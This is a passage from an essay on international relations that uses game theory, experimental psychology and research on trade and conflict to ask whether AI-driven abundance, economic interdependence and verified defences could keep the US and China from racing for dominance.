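The argument from abundance depends on leaders preferring a good share of a much richer world to a bid for nearly all of it. Drexler assigned payoffs to this choice in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), an essay on how one power might press another into an arrangement that benefits both. Two states each choose between seeking defensive stability, in which neither can conquer the other, and seeking dominance. The first number in each cell is the state's own payoff and the second is its rival's.

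| | Rival seeks stability | Rival seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **State seeks stability** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **State seeks dominance** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Cooperation scores within 5 points of victory because Drexler assumes that extra wealth adds little to the welfare of a state that is already rich. His own question marks stand for a contest that either side might win.

### A sure 95 or a gamble on 100

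Suppose a leader can take a certain payoff of 95 or try for dominance, which yields 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. If the probability of success is p, the attempt has an expected payoff of 100p − 100(1 − p). This is more than 95 only if p is above 97.5 per cent, so even a leader with a 19-in-20 chance of success should take the certain payoff.

The threshold stays high even if defeat is milder. It is 95 per cent if the loser ends up at 0 and 90 per cent if the loser ends up at 50. The value a leader places on cooperation matters more. A leader who rates a shared world at 50 and defeat at −100 would gamble if the chance of winning were above 75 per cent.

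But a leader can't be sure of getting 95, because the payoff depends on what the rival does. If the rival seeks stability, a state gets 95 by doing the same and 100 by seeking dominance. If the rival seeks dominance, a state that seeks stability gets −100, while one that also seeks dominance has some chance of winning. Seeking dominance is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Yet if both states seek dominance and have equal chances, each can expect 0, far less than the 95 each would get if both sought stability. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the kind of coordination problem that Bostrom thought a singleton could solve.

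Drexler's numbers do not support his claim that states with mutual confidence and "informed, rational choice" would cooperate, since a leader who is confident that the rival will cooperate can gain 5 points by attacking. The claim would follow if attacking a cooperator yielded less than 95. In the matrix, the attacker is certain to win. But if an attack can fail, and a failed attack scores −100, the expected value of attacking falls below 95 when the chance of success is below the same 97.5 per cent threshold, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

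A "stag hunt" replaces it. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both cooperation and conflict are stable, and each side will cooperate if it trusts the other enough. Suppose an attack on a cooperator succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a failed attack leaves the target with 95. A leader should then cooperate only if at least 84 per cent sure that the rival will too. If attacks succeed 75 per cent of the time, being 53 per cent sure is enough. The success rate depends mostly on how effective defences are.

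### Shared danger as a reason to hold back

Other models of the AI race reach a similar result. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that each develop AGI carefully or hurriedly. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either hurries, both suffer a loss c from accidents, misuse or conflict. A careful country facing a hurried one has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If one country is careful, the other therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by hurrying, but loses c.

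With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, the gain is 24. If c is 10, hurrying is better for each country whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, neither country has a reason to change course when both are careful, but the same is true when both are hurrying.

In another version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. If c is 10, hurrying still has a net advantage of 14 when AGI arrives. Suppose the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per round, and each country chooses its pace once. Care is then stable if it earns at least 1.6 more per round than hurrying alone would. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the required difference is 14. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive sooner, which is a problem for the view that leaders will begin to cooperate late.

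*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, focuses on the danger that the winner's own AI will destroy everybody. If victory is worth W, catastrophe does harm D and nothing happens if neither side builds, then building alone is a bad bet once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). That is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, although fear of losing is the usual argument for racing. In Drexler's matrix, where the alternative to victory is worth 95, a 2.5 per cent chance of catastrophe would make building a bad bet even for a state that was certain to beat its rival.

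*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise allows the costs of racing to outweigh the benefits of winning. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. These results describe what leaders would do if they believed in the risks. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers and rewards, but a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

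### Can anyone be confident of winning?

Drexler expects caution mainly because no state could honestly claim a 97.5 per cent chance of victory. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he writes that the leading powers can't tell what the next generation of AI will do, whether computing power will remain a bottleneck, what a rival has developed or stolen, or whether a cyberattack could cripple their own data centres. In 2023, Americans discovered that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Automated research adds to the uncertainty, because researchers are more willing to try unfamiliar designs when experiments are cheaper.

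Even a small doubt of this kind has a large effect. Suppose a government's analysts put its chance of winning at 99 per cent if their assessment of the rival is right, and at 50 per cent if it is wrong. For the overall chance of winning to reach 97.5 per cent, the government has to be about 97 per cent sure that the assessment is right.

In an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give anybody high confidence in a first strike that disarms a nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores almost at once, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender can add decoys and choose its movements at random. If an attacker had to find and destroy 100 weapons and had an independent 99 per cent chance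 with each, it would destroy them all only 37 per cent of the time. To have a 97.5 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.975 per cent chance with each.

Fearon's argument is convincing about a deliberate attack on a well-prepared nuclear state, but he is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Drexler has a related worry. He accepts that one side might eventually pull so far ahead that everyone could see who would win, and that the losing side might then take desperate measures. He mentions a possible high-altitude nuclear explosion off the coast, which would wreck data centres far inland without directly killing anyone.

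Uncertainty may also lead a government to race, because if it doesn't know what its rival has built, it can't be sure the rival is holding back. Drexler himself says in *Coercive Cooperation* that, under deep uncertainty, arming to deter an enemy looks the same as arming to defeat one.

### Confidence without justification

Drexler claims that no state can have *justifiable* confidence, but leaders act on whatever confidence they have. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do.

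In 2006, Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers led fictional countries in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, the volunteers predicted how they would rank among all the players. On average they expected to rank well above the middle, which is impossible for the group as a whole, and those with the highest expectations were more likely to attack without provocation. The volunteers had no advisers and risked no lives, but Jeffrey Friedman tested nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries and found that the great majority were overconfident too. Statements they judged 90 per cent likely to be true were true far less often than that.

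The record of real wars also suggests that leaders often fight with a chance of success well below Drexler's threshold of 97.5 per cent. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam counted the outcomes of wars between states since 1816, leaving out draws. Democracies won about 93 per cent of the wars they started, and dictatorships about 60 per cent. Some of those leaders may have known that the odds were poor and thought defeat tolerable, and there is least evidence about war between nuclear powers.

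### Risk-taking when behind

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, gives a reason to expect some leaders to be cautious and others reckless. When they gave people in Israel hypothetical choices, 80 per cent preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. But 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble would lose them more on average. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and many will take bad odds to avoid a loss. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the study in 19 countries in 2020 and found mostly the same patterns, though some were weaker.

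A leader's reference point therefore matters under the theory. A leader who compares the future with the present sees 95 as an enormous gain. Kahneman and Tversky later estimated that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains, which raises the threshold for gambling from 97.5 to 98.5 per cent. A leader who regards world dominance as the nation's due starts from 100 and sees 95 as a small loss compared with the 200 points at risk. On their estimated curve for losses, the threshold falls only to about 96 per cent. Prospect theory thus hardly changes the choice for a leader who really has 95 on offer.

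Prospect theory matters much more for a leader who expects to lose the race. If the rival's dominance is worth −100, any alternative looks better, and the theory suggests that such a leader may also reject a compromise that would limit the damage. McDermott used it to explain President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran in April 1980. The hostages had been captive for months and Carter was in political trouble at home. On this account, he already saw himself as losing, so he chose a risky military operation over safer options. Eight servicemen died in the attempt. The explanation is plausible, but historians who know the outcome can usually find a reference point that makes the theory fit.

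Experiments with politicians avoid that problem. Lior Sheffer and colleagues tested members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and reported in 2018 that framing a choice as a gain or a loss affected their willingness to take risks, as it does with other people. The politicians were also more inclined than ordinary citizens to stick with a failing policy after investing in it. These were short questionnaires about imaginary choices, but they don't support the idea that political experience frees people from these tendencies.

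In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested behaviour in a race directly by pairing volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice paid more and moved the player one and a half steps, but raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

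The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely under the 90 per cent maximum than under the 60 per cent one, and that a separate test of attitudes to risk would show who played unsafely. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The effect of being ahead or behind was less reliable than the response to the opponent, as it was barely significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in another. If the pattern holds for governments, a rival's last move could influence them more than the size of the danger.

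### Who leads, and what they personally stand to lose

Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam compared the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004 with records of military disputes. The leaders most likely to start disputes and wars were former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. Leaders may learn caution from combat, and rebels may learn that violence works. But countries that expect war may also choose such leaders, and statistical adjustments can only partly separate the effect of leaders' experience from the effect of how they were chosen. For Drexler's argument, this means that a settlement has to survive changes of leader, since a successor with a different past might judge the same odds differently.

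A leader's own payoffs can also differ greatly from the nation's. Suppose peace would be worth 95 to the country but would remove its ruler from power, so the ruler rates it at 20. If victory is still worth 100 to the ruler and defeat −100, the chance of victory needed to justify gambling falls from 97.5 to 60 per cent. A ruler who expects a peaceful settlement to end in prison or death may rate it at −100, and would then gamble at any odds. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". Hein Goemans used it to explain why Germany's leaders expanded their aims during the First World War as their prospects worsened. They expected even a moderate defeat to bring revolution, so they had little reason to settle for one.

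Fear of losing office doesn't always have this effect. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans studied how leaders left power and what happened to them afterwards. They reported in 2011 that leaders at risk of a forcible removal, such as a coup, were more likely to start international conflicts, while those at risk of an ordinary removal, such as an election defeat, were less likely to. Someone who can retire safely has more to lose from a war. This is a reason to prefer settlements that leave rulers secure at home, though the people they rule may not want that.

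Private interests can also favour racing even when the leader faces no threat. A 2023 essay in TIME points out that most people may not care which technology company wins, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that building a superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. The post's author replied that most people in government don't yet take this into account. If they begin to, an elderly leader might accept a danger to the whole country that a younger one would refuse.

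### Caring about the rival's share

The argument so far assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. In a footnote, Drexler concedes that his numbers "may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering sacred territory. He adds, not very seriously, that each side can instead enjoy thwarting the other's supposed plan to rule the world. International relations scholars have long debated a more serious version of this problem, which they call relative gains.

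In 1988, Joseph Grieco argued that states with no higher authority to protect them worry about who gains more from cooperation, because a partner may later become an enemy. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff and k is how much weight the state gives to the difference. In a later book, he used this idea to explain disputes between the United States and the European Community over trade rules.

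If both states get 95, there is no gap between them, so k has no effect. But winning yields 100 + 200k and losing yields −100 − 200k, so a larger k widens the difference between winning and losing while the value of peace stays at 95.

| Concern about the gap (k) | Value of winning | Chance of winning needed to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 120 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 74% |
| 1 | 300 | 66% |

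Even a slight concern about the gap undoes much of the caution in Drexler's matrix.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. Suppose a deal gives one state 10 and its partner 15. If the partner is its only rival and k is 1, the deal is worth 5 to the first state. If the partner is one of ten equal rivals and the other nine gain nothing, the average rival gains 1.5, far less than the state's 10. If the state refused, others willing to cooperate would get the benefits instead. Snidal's argument is reassuring for a world of many powers, but developers in only two countries make most leading AI models, which is close to Grieco's case.

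In Robert Powell's model, also from 1991, a state cares only about its own final wealth and has no fixed dislike of others' gains. If war costs little enough to be a real option, a rival that gains more today may use the difference to attack, so the state will refuse deals that favour the rival. If war costs too much, the rival's extra gains do no harm and the state can accept an unequal bargain. On this view k results from insecurity. That helps Drexler's case, because reliable defences could reduce k, though they would do less about a leader who wants to be first for its own sake.

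### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. He also noted that Trump had said the main thing in the AI race was beating China, which, taken literally, means Trump wants a relative gain.

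President Xi has spoken of shared benefits. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He may mean it, but the leader of a country trying to catch up would also say this. At the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also said people had to manage the technology's "bad elements" very carefully.

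The two leaders met in Shenzhen the same day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

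These statements are evidence of how the two governments want others to see their aims. A state that meant to settle for a safe share could have made each of them, but so could one that wanted time to get ahead. Decisions that require a sacrifice are more informative. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reported that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China in the week of the summit. The new rules also covered Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. American chip companies and data-centre owners lose sales under such rules, but the US government says the rules are needed for national security, which is the motive Powell's model would predict.

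## Has trade kept rival powers at peace?

For nearly three centuries, people have argued that countries which grow rich from one another have good reason not to fight. This is the closest thing to a historical test of Drexler's premise about abundance, because in both arguments leaders give up a possible conquest when peace is worth more to them. Governments have kept records of trade and war long enough to check the older claim, though researchers still disagree about what the records show.

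### From Montesquieu to the capitalist peace

Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that "peace is the natural effect of trade" (translation quoted in Polachek, 2007, *How trade affects international interactions*). He argued that two countries that trade come to depend on each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Later economists treated the lost trade as a cost of war. If trade with a neighbour provides 5 per cent of a country's income, a four-year war that stops it costs a fifth of a year's income, not counting the deaths.

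The British journalist Norman Angell went further and argued that even victory doesn't pay. By the time he wrote *The Great Illusion* (1910), much of a modern country's wealth consisted of credit, contracts and skilled work, which an army can't carry home. If German troops emptied the Bank of England, the panic would also ruin German banks and merchants who did business in London. If Germany annexed a province, its people would still own their farms and factories, and the average German would be no richer.

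As the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out, Angell argued four years before the First World War that war was irrational, and he blamed it on common but naive beliefs about power. Many people misremember him as saying that war had become impossible. The war didn't refute his argument, and it left several of the winners deep in debt. But it also showed that leaders can start a war that makes almost everyone poorer, and that is also the main risk to Drexler's argument. Angell hoped to change leaders' beliefs by explaining their interests to them, and Drexler gives analysts and advisers much the same job.

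In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) looked beyond trade and found that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests all make armed disputes less likely. Land matters less to a country whose wealth comes from skills and investment. Open financial markets also help rivals to bargain, because threatening war frightens investors, and a leader who is willing to lose their investment shows that the threat is serious. This version of the older claim is the closest to Drexler's, since in both getting richer makes conquest less attractive. Gartzke also argued that these economic factors explain the peace between democracies. Allan Dafoe disputed that in 2011, after finding problems in the statistics.

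### A third fewer deadly disputes

In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) examined nearly 10,000 pairs of countries between 1885 and 1992. They recorded when one country threatened, displayed or used force against the other, and when such a dispute killed at least one member of the armed forces. To measure dependence on trade, they divided the trade between the two countries by each one's GDP and used the lower figure, because the less dependent country has less to lose by fighting.

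They predicted deadly disputes from seven years of each pair's past trade, past disputes and other characteristics. If adding past trade improves a prediction that already accounts for past disputes, trade is a plausible cause of peace. For two neighbouring minor powers with little trade and no recent conflict, the chance of a deadly dispute was 0.86 per cent a year. At a high level of trade, it was 0.58 per cent, about a third lower. If each year were independent, the chance of at least one deadly dispute over 30 years would fall from 23 to 16 per cent.

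Other factors reduced the risk more than trade did. Raising the less democratic country's level of democracy from low to high cut it by 86 per cent, and shared membership of many international organisations cut it by 43 per cent. When the stronger country's advantage rose from 1.3 to 1 to about 51 to 1, the risk fell by 71 per cent, more than twice the effect of trade. This is evidence for Bostrom's side of the argument and a problem for anyone who hopes for several powers of similar strength. However, some of that peace may come from weak countries giving in, which is the kind of order Drexler wants to avoid.

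### Why the studies disagree

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about trade. Her data covered 1870 to 1938 and included 14,341 yearly observations of pairs of countries, 270 armed disputes and 14 wars. Low or moderate interdependence made disputes less likely, but extensive interdependence made them more likely. She found no effect on wars, but a modest effect would have been hard to detect with only 14 of them.

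Part of the disagreement is about how to measure interdependence. Barbieri used a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used trade with that partner as a share of GDP. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $1,000 billion. The first does $100 billion of trade, half of it with one neighbour. The second does $800 billion of trade, $80 billion of it with the same neighbour. The first country is five times as dependent on the neighbour as the second by Barbieri's measure (50 per cent against 10), but less dependent by Oneal and Russett's (5 per cent against 8).

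Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, showed that the two measures are linked by a simple formula:

trade share = (trade with the partner / GDP) ÷ (total trade / GDP)

A high trade share can therefore mean that a country is fairly closed to everyone else. When Gartzke and Li tested both measures on the same data, a high trade share was associated with more disputes, while high dependence relative to GDP was associated with fewer. They concluded that the choice of measure was enough to explain the conflicting results. Barbieri and Peters (2003), in *Measure for Mis-measure*, objected that some of their measures were incompatible with Barbieri's and that the mathematics didn't support the conclusion. Oneal (2003), in *Measuring Interdependence and Its Pacific Benefits*, sided with Gartzke and Li.

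Results also depend on which pairs of countries researchers include. Thousands of pairs, such as Bolivia and Mongolia, barely trade and have no reason to fight. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, applied their critics' methods to all pairs from 1950 to 1992 and found no link between trade and peace. They did find a link among neighbours and pairs that included a major power, which account for most disputes.

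Reverse causation is harder to deal with, because peace also encourages trade. Oneal and Russett found that a deadly dispute between two countries reduced their trade by 33 per cent the next year and 26 per cent the year after. Some researchers who modelled both directions of causation at once concluded that trade had no reliable effect on peace. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade does promote peace*, replied that one such study hadn't properly controlled for the size of countries. Large countries trade more and also get into more disputes, which can hide any calming effect of trade. With better controls, they again found that trade promoted peace.

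A cleaner test would use something that changes trade but has no other connection with war. Philippe Martin and colleagues tried this in 2008 with the tariff reductions that rich countries grant to poor ones. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, ran their code and found impossible values in the tariff data. After he corrected them, the method no longer gave usable results, so he used past trade instead, as Oneal and Russett had.

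Ito's data cover 1976 to 2014. One country took or threatened military action against another in about 0.44 per cent of his yearly observations, and he estimated that doubling trade lowered the risk by roughly 0.05 percentage points. The effect was clearest between democracies and weak or almost absent if one country was authoritarian, perhaps because such a government has less to fear from voters and businesses that want peace. Since the two leading AI powers are a democracy and a one-party state, this suggests that trade may do little to restrain them.

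The studies suggest it is more likely than not that trade modestly reduces conflict. But they mostly cover small disputes between countries that are not great powers, and great-power wars are too rare for us to learn much about them from averages.

### Expectations in 1914 and 1941

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care less about present trade than about the trade they expect. A country that relies on foreign oil has a reason to keep the peace while it expects the oil to keep coming, but a reason to seize the wells if it expects to be cut off.

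Suppose trade is worth 10 to a country, losing it would cost 20, and fighting for its own supplies is worth −4. If the country thinks trade has a probability q of continuing, peace is worth 10q − 20(1 − q), so it prefers peace if q is above 53 per cent. If it becomes twice as dependent, with 20 to gain and 40 to lose, it needs to be at least 60 per cent confident. Greater dependence makes peace more valuable to a confident country and more frightening to a doubtful one. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

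Fear of losing trade could explain why Germany went to war in 1914 while its trade was flourishing. Britain was among its best customers, but Germany depended on imported ore and food. Copeland argues that German leaders feared Britain, France and Russia would use tariffs and colonial preferences to shut Germany out. In September 1914 the German chancellor approved a plan for a customs union across central Europe under German leadership, but the war had already begun, so the plan is weak evidence of why Germany started fighting. German generals also feared the growth of the Russian army, a motive for preventive war that had little to do with trade.

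Japan fits the theory better. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets in July 1941 and soon cut off the oil. Japan had reserves for roughly two years. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the United States froze its assets in response to its advance into southern Indochina. Japan's leaders could have kept the oil by giving up conquests, so their fear of losing trade came largely from their own aggression.

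In a 2015 book, Copeland found that expectations about trade mattered in most of about 40 great-power cases since 1790. Oneal and Russett, who tested an earlier version of the theory, found no support for it. They assumed that leaders expect recent trends to continue, and compared three pairs of countries that ended with the same level of trade. The predicted annual risk of a deadly dispute was 0.58 per cent if trade had been steady, 0.61 per cent if it had risen from nothing and 0.55 per cent if it had fallen by half. Copeland's theory implies that the risk should be highest when trade is falling. But the pair with falling trade had traded more over the whole period, which by itself would lower the predicted risk. Past trends are also a poor guide to expectations, because an embargo can end a long period of trade growth within days.

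### Chips, rare earths and control of a hub

A small amount of trade can give one country great power over another if the other cannot buy elsewhere. In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this "weaponised interdependence". They observed that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch others or cut them off. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. After 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under Western pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its oil.

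Advanced chips pass through several such hubs. American rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can stop a factory in Taiwan from supplying a Chinese customer. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and hard drives. The US Geological Survey estimated that the United States imported only $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, about 0.0006 per cent of its GDP. This trade would barely affect Oneal and Russett's measure, yet losing it could stop factories.

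Both governments used these powers in 2025. In April, after President Trump had raised tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for several days. Washington had meanwhile restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules, but it relented in July. In October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign products with traces of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licence requirements. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own restrictions to many Chinese subsidiaries.

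Trump relaxed the chip controls further in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Washington changed course again in November 2026 and tightened the rules. For Copeland, such reversals would matter more than the number of chips on sale at any moment, because Chinese leaders can't count on next year's supply.

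*The complex structure of commercial peace* (Gartzke, 2016) is more hopeful, arguing that interdependence can substitute for violence as well as deter it. In 2025 the United States and China were each able to hurt the other and extract concessions without using force, and both then de-escalated. But each has a reason to escape its dependence. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and China is spending heavily on its own chip industry. If they succeed, they will have less power to coerce each other and less trade to lose by fighting.

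### Gains that might survive a war

Two countries gain from trade only while they keep trading, so a war destroys those gains even for the winner, except for what it can take by force. But AI-driven growth might continue in the winner's own data centres and factories. Drexler's thousandfold model assumes this, since a successful aggressor in the model takes 90 per cent of the enlarged total.

Whether the winner gains from such a victory depends on how much the war destroys. Nine-tenths of what remains is worth more than half of the undamaged total only if more than five-ninths of the total survives. If a war would destroy more than four-ninths, perhaps because power stations and data centres are easy targets, even certain victory would leave the winner worse off than peaceful sharing, and the case for peace is as strong as Angell's. But a quick seizure that left most of the machinery intact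 could leave the winner much better off.

The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, fears such a seizure in Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He argues that China could try to gain political control of TSMC without an invasion, for instance by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to resist. His reasoning is close to Copeland's. He quotes Anthropic's claim that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, and thinks Beijing has good reason to feel insecure.

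But seizing TSMC's chip factories would not be enough to keep them running. They need machines and servicing from the Dutch company ASML, and materials, software and engineers from several countries. Ferguson doubts that the West would carry out its threats to destroy the factories or stop servicing them, because America needs the chips too. That is a good argument before a takeover, but once China controlled the supply, Western governments would have much less to lose by withholding parts and service. For now, Angell's reasoning applies fairly well to the chip industry.

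Automation could weaken that protection. Whether in 1910 or 2026, a conqueror needs skilled people to keep working, and they may flee, strike or do their jobs badly. If AI systems could run the factories and robots could repair them, the conqueror would need far less cooperation. This would also weaken Gartzke's point that conquest has lost its value for rich countries.

AI could also let countries do without one another. With cheap solar power, artificial materials and automated factories, a country in Japan's position in 1941 would not need foreign oil. It would lose its reason to seize oilfields, but also a reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers. In 2008, Martin and colleagues reported that trade between two countries made conflict between them less likely, while their trade with the rest of the world made it more likely, apparently because each could manage without the other.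 Ito reproduced this pattern when he compared trade and conflict in the same year, but not when he used trade from four years earlier, so it supports the concern only tentatively.

The leading powers are still a long way from full self-sufficiency and will need each other's chips, machines and minerals while they compete to build advanced AI. A government that expects to make its own chips within a few years has a reason to wait, provided it can survive a cut-off in supply until then. Its rival can expect its control over chips to fade, so it has a reason to use that control early.

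## Can verified defences give security without dominance?

If AI lets countries do without one another's oil and chips, the fear of losing trade will do less to keep them at peace. Drexler's fourth premise, that verified defences can keep each power safe, then matters more. The obstacle is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. A country that buys tanks because it fears invasion gives its neighbour the same fear, and the neighbour buys tanks too.

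### Jervis's four cases

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis worked out when this dilemma is severe and when it almost disappears, which depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If it costs a state 50 cents to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack forces, two states with equal budgets can both be safe. If it costs two dollars, neither can keep up by defending, and each may decide that its best protection is to strike first.

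It also matters whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. This is easier with forts, which can't be used to invade, than with tanks, which can be used to stop an invasion or to lead one.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell attack forces from defence forces** | The most dangerous case. Even peaceful states arm to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close, in its leaders' eyes. | States still alarm one another, but cautious ones can all be safe. Jervis put most of history here. |
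| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can recognise one another and get warning of an attack, but the attack may still succeed. | The safest case. A state can protect itself without threatening anybody. Two nuclear powers would be in this position if they relied on missile submarines that neither could find. |

In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, but Europe's leaders expected attack to win because Prussia had won quick victories a generation earlier. Jervis thought that if they had known defence was stronger, each army would have rushed to its own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. A defensive advantage therefore does little to make countries safer unless their leaders believe it exists.

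In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler applies this scheme to AI, which he thinks could move the world from the most dangerous case to the safest. Verification would let states tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and AI-designed defences would protect each state without threatening others. He believes the main obstacle is that leaders assume this is technically impossible and so never consider it.

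### Defence by weight of numbers

Drexler argues that states with AI-run factories could build enough defences to overwhelm an attack, even if each attacking weapon were much harder to stop than to make. His argument therefore doesn't require weapons technology itself to favour defence. In his December 2024 essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he calls the concept of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that attack and defence forces are about the same size.

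A simple model (not Drexler's) shows what this requires. Suppose two powers can each build 10,000 weapons, and it takes ten interceptors to stop one attacking missile. If both divide their production equally, each has 5,000 missiles and 5,000 interceptors. In an attack, the interceptors would stop 500 missiles and 4,500 would get through. Suppose instead that the powers agree to keep only 100 missiles each and build 9,900 interceptors. Each can then stop 990 missiles, so both are safe with the same technology. A power that cheated would need almost 900 hidden missiles, about 9 per cent of its total production, to get one through. Inspectors could therefore miss a small violation without disaster.

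If production grows a thousandfold and the limit stays at 100 missiles, each power can stop about a million. Old arsenals become harmless, but a cheat still has to divert only about 10 per cent of its production to break through. Both sides are safe because they put far more into defence than attack, and growth doesn't create that imbalance by itself. Flexible factories could also reverse the imbalance quickly. If a power could replace 1 per cent of its forces every day, it would need only ten days of unnoticed production to break through.

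The war in Ukraine is some evidence that defending with large numbers of drones can work. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the technology investor Charles Ferguson (2026) describes "drone walls", each made up of thousands of coordinated drones. By his account, Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, and Russia can no longer advance despite its much larger army, though he attributes this partly to Russian incompetence. Ukraine also sends drones against oil facilities up to 1,000 miles away. Drones may therefore have strengthened defence on this front, but they haven't made defence any easier to distinguish from attack.

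The simulated contests that Drexler proposed in section 32 of his 2019 report also rely on giving the defenders far greater resources than the attackers, who have technical advantages. But section 32.4 assumes that nobody opposes the preparations, whereas a rival state can see the defences being built and act before they are finished.

### Why missile shields alarm rivals

A modest missile shield is most useful to a country that attacks first, whatever its owner intends. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and one builds a shield that can stop 200. If its rival attacks first with all 1,000, 800 still get through. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 85 per cent of its rival's warheads, the rival has only 150 left to fire back, and the shield can stop them all.

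The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and they reduced this to one site in 1974. Both countries left most of their people undefended so that neither would doubt its own ability to retaliate. The United States had already started putting several warheads on each missile, partly to get past the Soviet defences around Moscow.

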